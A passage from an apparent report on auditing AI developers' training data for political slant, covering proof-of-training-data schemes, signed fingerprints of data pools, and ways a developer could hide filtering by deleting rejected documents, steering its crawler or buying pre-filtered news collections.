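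These checks do not catch omission from the declared corpus. A developer can drop half of the articles critical of a leader, declare the rest, train on exactly what it declared and pass every test. The checks catch only a developer that declares the critical articles and then leaves them out of training. Even then, a random sample may miss the omission, because articles about one leader may be a tiny part of the corpus. An auditor would be more likely to find it by testing every declared article about that leader.

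Proof of training data is still useful when combined with the comparison between kept and rejected documents. The comparison can show that the declared corpus is fair, and the proof can show that the developer trained the model on it.

Other proposals have similar aims. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which the developer combines hashes of its data and training steps into a single fingerprint and signs it, so that it cannot later change its account of them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, notes that checking every checkpoint amounts to repeating the training run, and that companies may not want to reveal their checkpoints for commercial reasons.

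### What a developer could still hide

A developer that expects an audit can hide a slant by deleting some of the documents it rejected. In the worked example, the filter removed 40 per cent of the critical documents and 20 per cent of the favourable ones. If the developer erases all trace of 1,500 rejected critical documents, the filter will appear to have removed only 900 of 4,500 critical documents, which is 20 per cent, the same rate as for favourable ones.

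A signed fingerprint of the whole pool, made before any filtering, would expose this deletion. None of these proposals was designed for rejected documents, but the same technique should work for them. The auditor could also check the developer's records against a public crawl. If the crawl includes 200 of the critical documents and 200 of the favourable ones, about 50 of the critical ones but none of the favourable ones would be missing from the records.

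A fingerprint cannot reveal that the developer never collected certain documents. A developer could set its crawler to skip the opposition press, or to visit it only once a year, so the pool would be slanted before anyone signed it. The auditor would need the crawler's instructions and logs as well as the documents. Comparing the pool with a public crawl could reveal the gap, unless the newspapers had blocked that crawl.

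A developer could also buy a news collection that a supplier has already filtered. The developer's own records would then show 6,800 articles about the leader and no political removals. The supplier may have acted on the developer's instructions, on a government's, or on its own idea of quality. To find out, the auditor would need the supplier's rejected documents and its correspondence with the developer. These could be hard to obtain if the supplier is in another country or bought the collection from someone else. By comparing the collection with a public crawl, the auditor could still find that it contains 60 per cent of the critical articles and 80 per cent of the favourable ones, but not who made that choice or why.
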